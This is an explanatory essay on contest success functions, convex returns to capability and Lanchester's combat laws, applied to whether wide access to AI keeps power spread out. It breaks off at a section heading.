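# Contest functions and increasing returns to capability: when a spread-out balance of power holds

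## What it means for spread-out capability to stay balanced

A contest is any situation, such as a war, lawsuit, election or market, in which rivals use what they have to win something they cannot all have. When the rivals are roughly equal, power may stay spread out among them for a long time, or the one with a slight advantage may end up with nearly everything. Economists and military analysts have several tools for telling these cases apart. The main one is the contest success function, or contest function for short, a formula that turns the rivals' capabilities or efforts into chances of winning or shares of a prize.

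These tools bear on a claim that has become common in arguments about artificial intelligence, that no one can dominate if everyone has strong tools. Elon Musk made it when he and others founded OpenAI in 2015. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* includes a statement that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no person or small group could have an "AI superpower". Sam Altman, Musk's co-chair, gave a different reason in an interview that the blogger Alexander (2015) quoted in *Should AI Be Open?*. Altman argued that most people are good and together contain the few who are not, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He still holds the general view. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that either a handful of companies will hold future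 power or people will hold it in a decentralised way, and that the second is much better.

The fullest recent version is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, meaning an AI lawyer better than any human one, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today. He reasons the same way about computer security and business.

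The thought experiment covers a world where one person has a superintelligent lawyer and a world where everyone has an equally good one, but not the case in between, where everyone has one and one litigant's is ten per cent better. The main objection to the claim concerns this case. If returns to capability are convex, so that each added unit yields more than the one before it, the litigant with the slightly better lawyer may win nearly every time, however good the other lawyers are. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raises a similar worry in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes of "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power" and fears that, with AI moving so fast, they could allow a sudden seizure of power.

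Zuckerberg concedes a version of the objection. He writes that an AI that improves itself might get 100 times or more intelligence out of each gigawatt, and so outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power. At a hundredfold, that fraction is about 1 per cent. Alexander argued in 2015 that OpenAI's plan makes sense if AI improves slowly, because many roughly equal systems will then probably exist side by side, but that there is little point in giving everyone a copy of the earlier version if AI leaps ahead within weeks.

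### The basic terms

*Capability* is whatever an actor brings to a contest (forces, computing power, skill, AI assistance), measured on a stated scale. For a removal firm it might be the number of workers. The scale matters because it can change how far apart rivals appear. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 per cent, a ratio of five to one. The United States had 40 notable models in 2024 to China's 15, a ratio of less than three to one. China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, so on that scale the order may reverse.

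An *edge* is the ratio of the best-equipped actor's capability to a typical rival's. If the fastest runner in a race runs at 11 kilometres an hour and a typical rival runs at 10, the fastest runner has an edge of 1.1.

A *diffused distribution* is a state in which many actors hold similar amounts of capability, like twenty market stalls of about the same size. Giving everyone the same tool is not enough to produce one. The Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not yet for everyone* argues that access to superintelligence will depend on who controls the chips, the energy and the infrastructure. Zuckerberg plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to hold an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. He even relies on this inequality for security, because he expects defenders to keep criminals in check by using more computing power to get more intelligence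 out of the same models. The same advantage would presumably also help a rich litigant outargue a poor one.

A *balance* is a state in which no actor can subdue the others and small edges do not grow into the power to do so. Capability can be diffused without being balanced. In a poker tournament, every player starts with the same number of chips, but one player ends up with all of them. That outcome is *hegemony*, in which one actor controls all or nearly all resources. Unequal capability can still be balanced. The best barber in a town may be far better than the rest, but one barber can give only so many haircuts in a day, so the others stay open.

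*Convex (increasing) returns* mean that each added unit of capability yields more than the one before it. In the usual example, two telephones make one possible connection, a third adds two more, and a fourth adds three. Returns can be large without being convex. A tool could make its users a thousand times more productive and still give them strictly proportional returns. Someone with ten per cent more of it would then get ten per cent more out of it, and the ratios between people would stay the same. So Amodei's "enormous returns" do not by themselves establish the objection, which needs returns that rise faster than capability does.

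### Three curves between capability and dominance

At least three separate relations, each with its own shape, connect greater capability to dominance, but arguments about power often leave them out.

The *winning curve* shows how the chance of winning changes with capability. It is steep in chess, where a slightly better player wins much more often than not, and gentler in backgammon, where dice reduce the better player's advantage. Zuckerberg describes a steep curve in the competition between AI companies. He writes that people always want the most advanced model, so even a two-month lead is very valuable.

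The *prize curve* shows how the size of the prize depends on how much a contestant wins. The prize can grow in proportion to winning, as when a lawyer who wins ten similar cases collects about ten times the damages she would from one. It can also jump at one point, as in a 100-seat parliament, where a party with 50 seats has influence but a party with 51 controls legislation.

The *reinvestment curve* relates the prize from one contest to capability in later ones. Prize money spent on a coach helps a player in next year's match, but a trophy doesn't. The economics of growth matters here. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, and as Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains, that ratio stays the same as long as both grow exponentially at the same rate. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the bigger country pulls away. The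 main force against this is copying, because others can imitate what the leader has to discover.

It is hard to predict whether a lead in capability will shrink or grow. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated two competing economic blocs under thousands of combinations of assumptions about advanced AI. In some simulations, copying and slow-moving investment eroded the lead and the blocs converged. In others, a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance. This could happen even without AI that improves itself, if using AI widely generated experience and income that went into better AI and more hardware. The model assumes that AI works reliably and can replace human labour completely, so its results are better evidence of which outcomes are possible than of how likely they are.

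An example shows that any one of the three curves can be convex while the others are not. Two catering firms, one with 11 cooks and the other with 10, compete for many similar jobs, and each year they spend all their earnings on cooks for the next year. If all three curves are proportional, the larger firm wins 1.1 times as many jobs, earns 1.1 times as much and hires 1.1 times as many cooks, so it stays 1.1 times as large as the other.

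Each of the next three cases squares one relation and leaves the other two unchanged. For the winning curve, customers are choosy, and the odds of getting a job rise with the square of the number of cooks. For the prize curve, a firm with twice as many jobs becomes well known and can charge double for each, so its income is four times as large. For the reinvestment curve, a firm with twice the income gets its cooks at half the wage, so it can hire four times as many. The table gives the larger firm's figures as a multiple of the smaller firm's.

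| Relation that is squared | Jobs won | Income | Cooks next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Winning curve | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Prize curve | 1.10 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Reinvestment curve | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.21 |

(The squaring applies to the odds of winning because a chance cannot go above 100 per cent. Every winning curve flattens near the top, however steep it is in the middle.)

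In all three squared cases the larger firm's edge is 1.21 after a year, but an observer who counted only the jobs won would notice something unusual in just one of them. If the same relation stays squared, the edge grows to 1.46 after two years, 2.14 after three, 4.6 after four and about 21 after five. The curves can also cancel out. If the odds follow the square of the number of cooks but income follows only the square root of the number of jobs, perhaps because a busy firm has to give discounts, the edge stays at 1.1 every year. Knowing that one curve is convex or flat is therefore not enough to tell whether the leader will take over.

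This also helps in reading Zuckerberg's essay, which contains two reinvestment curves. In the passage on competition, rivals copy and absorb innovations within months, so a lead is valuable but temporary. In the passage on self-improvement, a lead helps the leader extend it. The balance he hopes for is fairly safe in the first case. In the second, he adds that either several labs would have to reach self-improvement at about the same time, or people would have to keep directing the large majority of computing power.

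### Balance of power among states

The phrase "balance of power" comes from international relations, where it names the theory that states survive by preventing any one of them from becoming strong enough to dominate the rest. When one state pulls ahead, the others build up their own forces or ally against it, although some weaker states join the strongest instead. Because a lead provokes a response, this mechanism is sturdier than the one in Zuckerberg's lawyer example, where nobody reacts to anyone else. Altman's 2015 picture of many AIs acting together against a bad one is closer to the theory.

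Still, the theory is incomplete without an account of how capability becomes victory. Three states with 10 units of capability each have twice the capability of a rival with 15 if they fight together. But if the rival can fight them one at a time with light losses, it has about 1.5 times its opponent's capability in every war. We can't tell which of these will happen by adding up capabilities. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a model of strategic competition between nations, omits this step. It treats national power in AI as determined by a country's total zettaFLOPS, a unit of computing speed equal to a billion trillion operations a second, which is a good scale for capability but leaves out the winning curve.

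Military history has many cases in which how weapons affected the outcome mattered more than how many each side had. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* notes that the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first thought of its planes as spotters for battleships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. The article's other example is the machine gun, which helped the attacker when only one side had it. When both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it contributed to the stalemate of the First World War.

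Equal possession of the machine gun produced a standoff because the weapon favoured defenders in trenches, so the example doesn't show that wide access prevents domination in general. If both sides have a weapon that favours the attacker, equal possession may reward whoever strikes first. The same article, which deals with AI systems built for particular tasks, also leaves open how AI will affect the balance of power. Military uses that draw on commercial AI should spread quickly and narrow the gaps between countries, while uses that come from secret defence research or need very expensive computing could give the first adopters a lasting advantage.

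### The questions to ask, in order

1. Which contest is it? A lawsuit, a market, a cyberattack and a war have different curves, and an edge in one may be worth little in another.
2. How decisive is an edge? *Decisiveness* is how sharply the outcome responds to an edge, in other words how steep the winning curve is.
3. What does the winner keep? A chess player gains a point in the standings, while a conqueror may gain factories, and the loser no longer has them.
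4. Does the lead grow? This depends on whether reinvested gains outrun copying by the rivals.
5. How do rivals respond? They can arm, combine or give up. Alexander expected a government to step in once someone had about a quarter of its power, which works only if the rise is slow enough for the government to notice.
6. What limits the gain? Strong defences, the threat of retaliation or a prize of fixed size can stop even a large edge from turning into control over everyone else.

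## Choosing a contest function and estimating its steepness

To find out how decisive an edge is, an analyst needs a formula for the winning curve and a number for its steepness. Most papers use one of two formulas.

### The ratio form

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the *ratio form* in 1980 to study rent-seeking, in which firms or lobby groups spend money to win a favour such as a monopoly. If two rivals have capabilities C₁ and C₂, the chance that rival 1 wins is

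p₁ = C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ)

so the odds, p₁ to p₂, are (C₁/C₂)ᵐ. With N rivals, each one's chance is its own Cᵐ divided by the total for everyone:

pᵢ = Cᵢᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ + … + Cₙᵐ)

The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is. At m = 1, the contest works like a raffle in which each unit of capability is a ticket. As m falls towards 0, capability matters less, and at 0 every rival has the same chance. As m rises without limit, the most capable rival's chance of winning approaches certainty, however small its lead. Lanchester's combat equations belong at this extreme, as Hirshleifer pointed out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989). The table gives the stronger rival's chance of winning a two-sided contest.

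| m | Edge of 1.1 | Edge of 1.5 | Edge of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 55% | 59% |
| 1 | 52% | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| 5 | 62% | 88% | 97% |
| 20 | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For small edges, each 1 per cent of edge adds about m/4 percentage points to an even chance of winning. At m = 2, a 10 per cent edge adds about five points. The worry about the litigant with the slightly better lawyer is therefore justified only if the curve is very steep. For a 10 per cent edge to win nine cases in ten, m has to be about 23.

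*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with m above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with m below 1 "poor-rewarding". A rival with a third of the total capability wins 41 per cent of the time at m = 0.5, a third of the time at m = 1, and 20 per cent of the time at m = 2.

A contestant with the same edge wins less often in a larger field. With an edge of 1.1 over each of nine equal rivals, its chance of winning is 11 per cent at m = 1, 15 per cent at m = 5 and 43 per cent at m = 20, compared with an even chance of 10 per cent. Even at m = 20, where the contest is very decisive, the leader is more likely to lose than to win, though it is far more likely to win than any single rival.

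The ratio form also shows when returns to capability are increasing. Hirshleifer worked out that if m is 1 or less, each added unit of capability always raises the chance of winning by less than the one before it. If m is above 1, returns increase at first and start to diminish when the chance of winning reaches (m − 1)/2m. At m = 3 that is one in three, which a contestant reaches with 79 per cent of its opponent's capability. This threshold is below one half for every m, so in a two-sided contest the stronger side always has diminishing returns. A steep curve can still give that side a large advantage, so for two rivals the important quantity is the curve's steepness near equality.

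With many rivals, the leader may well be on the convex part of the curve. Against nine equal rivals at m = 2, returns increase until the leader has a 25 per cent chance of winning, which takes about 1.7 times the capability of each rival. An actor therefore has a stronger reason to push ahead in a crowded field than against one opponent of its own size.

### The difference form

Hirshleifer proposed the *difference form* as an alternative. It is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the rivals:

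p₁ = 1 / (1 + exp[k(C₂ − C₁)])

With N rivals, each one's chance of winning is exp(kCᵢ) divided by the sum of the same expression for all of them, where Cᵢ is a rival's capability and k is the decisiveness. At k = 0 every rival has the same chance, and for very large k the strongest almost always wins. With two rivals, a side's returns to capability increase until it equals its enemy and diminish after that. Hirshleifer thought this suited war, where a side gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger.

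In the ratio form, a side with no capability loses everything, even against a single soldier, but in the difference form it keeps something. With k = 0.04, it still has a 12 per cent chance, or share, against an opponent with 50 units.

The ratio and difference forms also treat growth in the size of both sides differently. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, asks how the chance of winning should compare when two fighters face one, when 1,001 face 1,000, and when 2,000 face 1,000. The ratio form gives two against one the same chance as 2,000 against 1,000. The difference form gives it the same chance as 1,001 against 1,000, which is hard to believe of armies.

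If the difference form is right, a technology that makes everyone ten times more capable can upset a balance of power without changing anyone's relative position. In the ratio form, the same growth does not change the odds. With k = 0.04 in the difference form, a rival with 110 units of capability beats one with 100 units 60 per cent of the time. If both grow tenfold, to 1,100 and 1,000, the ratio between them is still 1.1, but the stronger rival wins 98 per cent of the time. Near equality, the difference form behaves like a ratio form whose m equals k times the rivals' common level of capability, so the tenfold growth raises m from about 4 to about 40.

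If k is held fixed on a logistic curve, the chances of winning can change when every rival grows in proportion. Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, derive a family of functions based on differences in effective effort, some of which keep the chances the same under such growth.

### Why the scale matters

The ratio and difference forms differ only in the scale used to measure capability. If an analyst replaces each capability with its logarithm, the gap between two rivals becomes the logarithm of their ratio, so a difference form with k on the log scale is the same as a ratio form with m = k on the original scale. "Increasing returns to capability" therefore has no definite meaning unless the analyst specifies the scale.

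In the Elo ratings that chess players use, for example, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one anywhere on the scale. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports a game-playing program rated almost 1,200 points below a perfect player, so it should win about one game in a thousand. Ratios of Elo ratings are meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary. A player rated 2,200 has 1.1 times the rating of one rated 2,000, but adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would cut that ratio to 1.07 without changing any prediction.

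Each Elo rating corresponds to a quantity called Bradley–Terry strength. A player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths, which is the ratio form with m = 1. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that Elo is this strength on a logarithmic scale. So if ratings rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, strength rises as a power of compute.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found such a line. Jones trained many programs to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and measured how the best ones improved with the computing power used in training. Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase added 500 Elo points. Since 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, m is 500/400, or 1.25, when capability is measured in training compute. Jones says a program needs about twice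 its opponent's compute to win two thirds of the games.

Whether the same Hex programs show increasing or diminishing returns depends on how capability is measured. Returns diminish throughout when the measure is Bradley–Terry strength. When it is training compute, they increase until a program wins one game in ten, then diminish. When it is Elo points, they increase until the program wins half its games, then diminish. An analyst judging whether a lead will grow should normally measure capability in the units in which actors acquire it, such as money, soldiers or chips, because a winner can reinvest in those units.

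The slope in the Hex results was the same for weak and strong programs, so doubling both players' compute would leave their chances of winning unchanged, as in the ratio form. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that the slope also stayed constant across board sizes, and that Neumann and Gros found similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. The pattern ends at perfect play, where more compute no longer helps and the leader's edge disappears. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* argues that strength against a fixed opponent could keep rising without limit in a game that has no draws and whose best strategy nobody knows.

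### What justifies each form

One way to justify a contest function is to start from axioms, general properties that such a function ought to have. The economist Stergios Skaperdas listed five in 1996: the outputs must be probabilities that sum to one; more effort must help the contestant who makes it and hurt the others; the chances must depend only on the efforts, not on who makes them; contests among a smaller group must follow the same pattern; and the odds between two contestants must not depend on a third. Together these axioms imply that each contestant's chance is some increasing function of its effort, divided by the sum of that function over all contestants.

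One further axiom then determines the form. If multiplying everyone's effort by the same number must leave their chances unchanged, only the ratio form remains. If adding the same amount must leave them unchanged, only the logistic difference form remains. An analyst can therefore choose between the forms by asking which of those two changes would make no difference in the contest at hand. Doubling both parties' spending on an election campaign would probably leave their chances about the same, but giving each party an extra million probably wouldn't if one had only a million to start with.

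The axiom about third parties is the most doubtful. Suppose two candidates are level in the polls and a third joins with almost the same platform as one of them. The newcomer takes votes mainly from the similar candidate, so the odds between the first two change. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013), a survey of the field, mentions empirical work in which the axiom fails in many real contests. The N-actor formulas need particular caution where rivals resemble each other or might act together.

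Another justification assumes that each contestant's performance depends on effort and luck, and that the best performance wins. If luck adds to effort and follows a bell curve, the result is the *probit* form, another S-shaped function of the gap in effort. If it adds to effort but follows an extreme-value distribution, the result is the logistic difference form. If luck multiplies effort and has a suitable distribution, the result is the ratio form. In this model, a higher m means that luck has less influence on who wins.

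Some forms follow directly from how a contest works. In an innovation tournament that Baye and Hoppe analysed, firms run independent experiments and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. Each experiment is equally likely to produce the best idea, so a firm that runs 11 of the 21 experiments has an 11 in 21 chance of winning. This is the ratio form with m = 1.

The contest function for a lawsuit can be steep or smooth, depending on how well the litigants can predict the judge. In a model by Skaperdas and Vaidya that the same survey describes, a judge weighs both sides' evidence and finds the defendant guilty if the probability of guilt passes a threshold. If the litigants know the threshold and the judge's starting opinion, luck plays no part, and slightly more evidence can decide the case. If they are unsure of the starting opinion, the same rule can produce a smooth curve of the ratio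 type. A small advantage in lawyers would therefore matter much more before a predictable judge.

Hirshleifer recommended the ratio form for a battlefield without distinguishing features, where both sides have full information and weapons never lose their effectiveness. He recommended the difference form for conflicts with refuges, imperfect information and a victor who gets tired or distracted, because the loser then keeps something. This is sensible insofar as the difference form leaves the loser a remnant, but the logistic curve also makes that remnant shrink quickly as the stronger side grows. With k = 0.04, a side with nothing keeps 12 per cent against 50 units and under 2 per cent against 100. An analyst who chooses the difference form because of refuges should check that the refuges would lose their usefulness that quickly.

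### Advantages, head starts and draws

Rivals with equal capability do not always have equal chances, because one may have better ground or a better case. Modelers usually account for this by multiplying one side's odds by a constant, which the lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* interpret as a measure of relative fighting skill, separate from decisiveness. Suppose the facts of a case double a litigant's odds. The opponent needs 1.41 times as much capability to cancel that advantage at m = 2 but only 1.04 times as much at m = 20, so in a very decisive contest a slightly better lawyer can offset a stronger case.

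A *head start* is a chance of winning that a contestant has without any effort. Skaperdas's requirement that only proportions matter rules out head starts. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, replaces it with a weaker axiom. This axiom concerns only how much each contestant's effort takes away from the others, compared with making no effort. It requires the ratio between any two contestants' power over each other to stay the same when all efforts grow in proportion. This gives a ratio form in which each contestant's term is b + aCᵐ, where b is the head start and a is a multiplier that can also differ between contestants.

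In Yu's simplest example, m = 1 and three contestants each have a head start of 1. If they make efforts of 2, 1 and 0, their chances of winning are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the efforts double, the chances become 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. A free basic version of an AI system, like the one Zuckerberg plans to offer, would work in much the same way. A free minimum protects the weaker side only while it is large compared with what people can buy on top. If everyone gets 10 units free and two rivals buy 2 and 1 more, the bigger buyer wins 52 per cent of the time. If they buy 200 and 100 more, the bigger buyer wins 66 per cent of the time.

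Draws also matter for a balance of power, because no contestant subdues another in a draw. Modellers allow for draws by adding a constant to the formula's denominator, which is like adding a contestant with fixed capability. With m = 2 and a constant of 100, rivals with 11 and 10 units of capability draw 31 per cent of the time, while rivals with 110 and 100 units draw less than 1 per cent of the time. So a balance that depends on draws can disappear as all the rivals grow, even when the formula without the constant depends only on the ratio of their capabilities.

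Standard contest functions share another property that analysts rarely choose deliberately. In the ratio form, extra effort by the leader always makes the trailing rival's next unit of effort less effective. At m = 1, the chance of winning for a rival with 1 unit of effort rises at a rate of 22 percentage points per unit when the leader has 2 units, and 19 when the leader has 3. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (Sorokin and Matros, 2026) calls this suppression and shows that it holds for every value of m.

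They propose a function that also permits the opposite, which they call empowerment:

P = ½ + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy)

Here x and y are the two efforts, P is the first player's chance of winning (cut off at 0 and 1), and c and b govern the returns to a player's own effort. The leader's effort suppresses the rival's if a is positive and makes it more effective if a is negative. Patent races can fit either case, since a leading firm's research closes off options for the follower when patents are strong, but when patents are weak the follower can copy the leader's results and its own research goes further. A model of AI competition that uses the ratio form rules out the second case within the contest, although copying is the main force that holds leaders back in growth models. Sorokin and Matros's model covers a single contest, so it cannot show whether the follower catches up over time.

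### Estimating decisiveness

In the ratio form, the logarithm of the odds of victory equals m times the logarithm of the capability ratio. An analyst with records of many contests can therefore estimate m with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. The estimate is the slope from regressing victory on the logarithm of the ratio.

Hwang estimated the steepness for 315 battles in seventeenth-century European wars, using the number of soldiers on each side, and for 188 observations from World War II. Hwang allowed for differences between armies so that an army's quality would not inflate the estimated effect of its size. The estimates were 0.70 (standard error 0.12) for the seventeenth century and 3.42 (standard error 0.68) for World War II. The table lists them with the value implied by Jones's Hex results.

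| Contest | Capability scale | m | Chance with an edge of 1.1 | Chance with an edge of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeenth-century battles | Soldiers | 0.70 | 52% | 62% |
| Hex between AI programs | Training compute | 1.25 | 53% | 70% |
| World War II battles | Combat power | 3.42 | 58% | 91% |

All three estimates are far below about 23, the steepness at which a 10 per cent edge wins nine times in ten. In these contests a small edge raised the chance of winning only slightly, at least within a single battle or game. A two-to-one advantage had a much larger effect, and in World War II it nearly decided the outcome.

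Some of the gap between 0.70 and 3.42 may come from a difference in how strength was measured, so it does not establish that modern weapons made strength about five times as decisive. The World War II data contain only a ratio of combat power, an index that includes more than headcount. Soldier numbers leave out guns, training and terrain, so they are a poorer measure of combat power, and a poor measure usually makes the estimated curve too flat. Hindsight may also bias the ratings, since historians who rate an army's strength know whether it won.

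Hwang also tested which form fits better, using a more general function with a parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. The estimate for the seventeenth century was 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which fits the ratio form but not the difference form. The ratio form was only slightly better at predicting outcomes, getting 68 per cent right compared with 65 per cent for the difference form. Hwang could not run the test for World War II because the data give only the ratio of the two sides' combat power, and the difference form needs the gap between them. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang, 2012) developed the general function further and estimated its parameter from battles in both periods.

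Choosing between the logistic and probit curves is much harder. Jia and colleagues cite studies that reached opposite conclusions, and a survey that judged that a reliable test would need an unrealistic amount of data. With suitable scaling, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point, but they imply very different odds for a very weak side. Where the logistic curve gives the underdog one chance in 3,000, the matching probit curve gives it less than one in 700,000. Data from fairly even contests therefore can't show how secure a dominant actor would be.

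A more basic difficulty is that contestants choose their efforts. If a general sends twice as many troops wherever the enemy has a strong fortress, larger armies will lose many battles, and numbers will look less decisive than they are. Effort can also respond to how the contest is going. Jia, one of the survey's authors, compared contest functions using American professional basketball. Jia dropped games in which a team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, since coaches often rest their best players then, and games after 31 March, when some teams already knew whether they would reach the play-offs and had less reason to try. Another remedy is to use an instrumental variable, which is something that changes effort without affecting the result in any other way. Some studies of conflict use rainfall.

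The economist Uwe Sunde recommended estimating from contests between two individuals, because team members may coordinate badly or leave the work to others, and contests with more competitors allow coalitions. Estimation also fails if one group of players wins every match against the rest, because a higher estimate of that group's strength always fits slightly better, so no finite estimate fits best.

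Data on wars have a further problem, because they leave out the wars that deterrence prevented. Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, found that countries that spent more on their armed forces were more likely to win, but that the effect was small. They argue that the true effect is probably larger, because wars tend to happen where extra spending failed to deter the enemy, and because rivals may respond by spending more themselves, which hides the advantage of spending. Spending is also measured on a different scale from soldiers or combat power, so their result does not translate directly into Hwang's m.

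### Common errors

The most common mistake is to pick m because it makes the mathematics easy. Jia and colleagues note that modellers often keep m at 1 or below because a stable solution in which nobody randomises may not exist otherwise. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), which discusses games where players divide their forces among several battlefields, defines Tullock's function with m = 1 and recommends it for market competition and cybersecurity investment. Setting m = 1 may be a reasonable starting point, but it means that a side with a 10 per cent edge wins only about 52 per cent of two-sided contests. Such a model is not evidence that small edges are harmless, because the modeller assumed this by choosing m = 1.

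Unlike m, the parameter k depends on the units. A k of 0.04 per soldier becomes 40 per thousand soldiers, so an analyst who changes the units without converting k will get meaningless results.

People also confuse one round with the whole contest. Suppose a player with an edge of 1.1 wins each round 52.4 per cent of the time, as at m = 1. If the match goes to whoever wins most of 101 independent rounds, that player wins it about 68 per cent of the time, roughly what a single round would give at m = 8. A battle, a campaign and a war can therefore have very different values of m even when the soldiers and weapons are the same, and a value estimated from battles may be too low for wars.

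Finally, an estimate from one field is weak evidence about another. The Hex figure is for training compute in a board game with fixed rules and no hidden information, so it does not show how decisive compute would be in a lawsuit or a cyberattack. If nobody has estimated m for a contest, it is better to run the analysis with several values and report the value at which the answer changes, so that readers can judge whether a curve that steep is plausible.

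## Lanchester's laws of combat and how they fit real battles

Contest functions turn capabilities into chances of winning without describing what happens in the contest. In a 1916 book on aircraft in warfare, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester instead modeled the fighting itself. He wrote equations for how fast two forces destroy each other and calculated who would be left at the end. His best-known result, the square law, is a common reason for thinking that a modest advantage in numbers matters far more than it seems to. Analysts have been testing the law against real battles since the 1950s, mostly with disappointing results.

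### Deriving the two laws

Let x and y be the numbers of fighters on two sides, and suppose that every fighter can see and shoot at any enemy. If each Y fighter puts a enemies out of action per day, and each X fighter puts b out of action, then

dx/dt = −a·y

dy/dt = −b·x

Each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves b·x dx = a·y dy. Integrating from the starting numbers x₀ and y₀ gives

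b(x₀² − x²) = a(y₀² − y²)

b·x² − a·y² therefore stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, X still has fighters when Y has none. Under this square law, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. When 1,100 fighters meet 1,000 equally good ones, the larger side destroys all 1,000 and loses about 642, leaving it with √(1,100² − 1,000²), or about 458.

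Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, attribute this to the larger side's advantage compounding during the battle. When the smaller side is down to 500, the larger has 678, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.1 to 1.36. When the smaller side is down to 200, the ratio is 2.5.

The linear law applies when the larger side cannot concentrate its attacks. In a narrow pass, for example, fighters may have to pair off while the spare members of the larger side wait their turn. Both sides then lose fighters in proportion to the number of duels, so the ratio of their losses is always a to b, and

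b(x₀ − x) = a(y₀ − y)

Unaimed fire leads to the same equation. If both sides shoot into an area without seeing anyone, the number of hits depends on how many are shooting and how many targets are in the area. Each side then loses fighters at a rate proportional to x times y, so the ratio of losses is again fixed. With 1,100 against 1,000 equal fighters, the larger side ends with 100. The table gives the share of the larger side that survives a fight to the finish.

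| Edge in numbers | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 14% | 1% |
| 1.1 | 42% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 33% |
| 2 | 87% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% |

The exponent 2 in the square law shows how to add up strength. It is not an estimate of m in the ratio form, because the larger side wins in every row under both laws.

The larger side is no longer certain to win if casualties are random. Suppose the next casualty is more likely to be on the side facing more shooters under the square law, and equally likely to be on either side under the linear law. The larger side then has the following chances of winning.

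| Forces | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 11 against 10 | 65% | 59% |
| 110 against 100 | 88% | 76% |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The same edge of 1.1 matters more in bigger battles because luck averages out. Under the square law, the first row corresponds to an m of about 6 and the second to an m of about 21. Hwang's estimate for World War II was only 3.42, although those armies had thousands of men. One likely reason is that fog or a bad order affects a whole army at once, so luck averages out less than it would if each casualty were independent. Even with independent casualties, the number of survivors is hard to predict. *Lanchester Equations*, a page by the Dupuy Institute, which compiles data on past battles, describes a book in which Brian McCue shows that the end state predicted by the square law is one of the least likely outcomes.

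### Numbers enter squared, quality only once

For a side with 500 fighters to match a side with 1,000, each fighter on the smaller side needs to be four times as effective, because 4 × 500² equals 1,000². If they are only three times as effective, the smaller side loses and the larger side keeps 500 of its 1,000. Likewise, a tank that costs twice as much has to be more than four times as effective to be worth buying, since the same budget pays for half as many.

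"Effectiveness" here is the ratio of b to a, so it includes protection as well as firepower. A fighter who shoots twice as fast and takes twice as long to hit is four times as effective. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons note that Lanchester had guns in mind, which rarely stop incoming bullets. When animals grapple, the stronger one is better at both injuring and avoiding injury, so individual quality may also be squared. The rule that quality is not squared holds only when an improvement affects attack or defence but not both.

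The square law seems to imply that returns to spending become more convex when technology lets actors buy more units, such as drones or copies of a program, instead of better ones. This is an inference from the equations, not a tested result. If an actor has 10 per cent more money than its rival and spends it on 10 per cent more drones of the same kind, its strength is 21 per cent greater. If it can only make each drone shoot 10 per cent faster, its strength is 10 per cent greater. Similarly, halving the price of a drone quadruples the strength that a budget can buy, while doubling its rate of fire only doubles it.

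The inference is more plausible for drones than for software. Drones can attack the same target together, and the enemy can shoot them down, as the equations assume, although a jammer that disables one may disable them all. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) notes that the equations can also describe attack and defence in computer networks. But a copy of a program that fails to break into a server usually survives to try again, so there may be no attrition. If the first copy fails because it cannot find a weakness, the thousandth identical copy may fail for the same reason. Copies help more when they can divide up a search or attack many servers at once, but even then the gain may be only proportional to their number.

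### Opponents who fight separately

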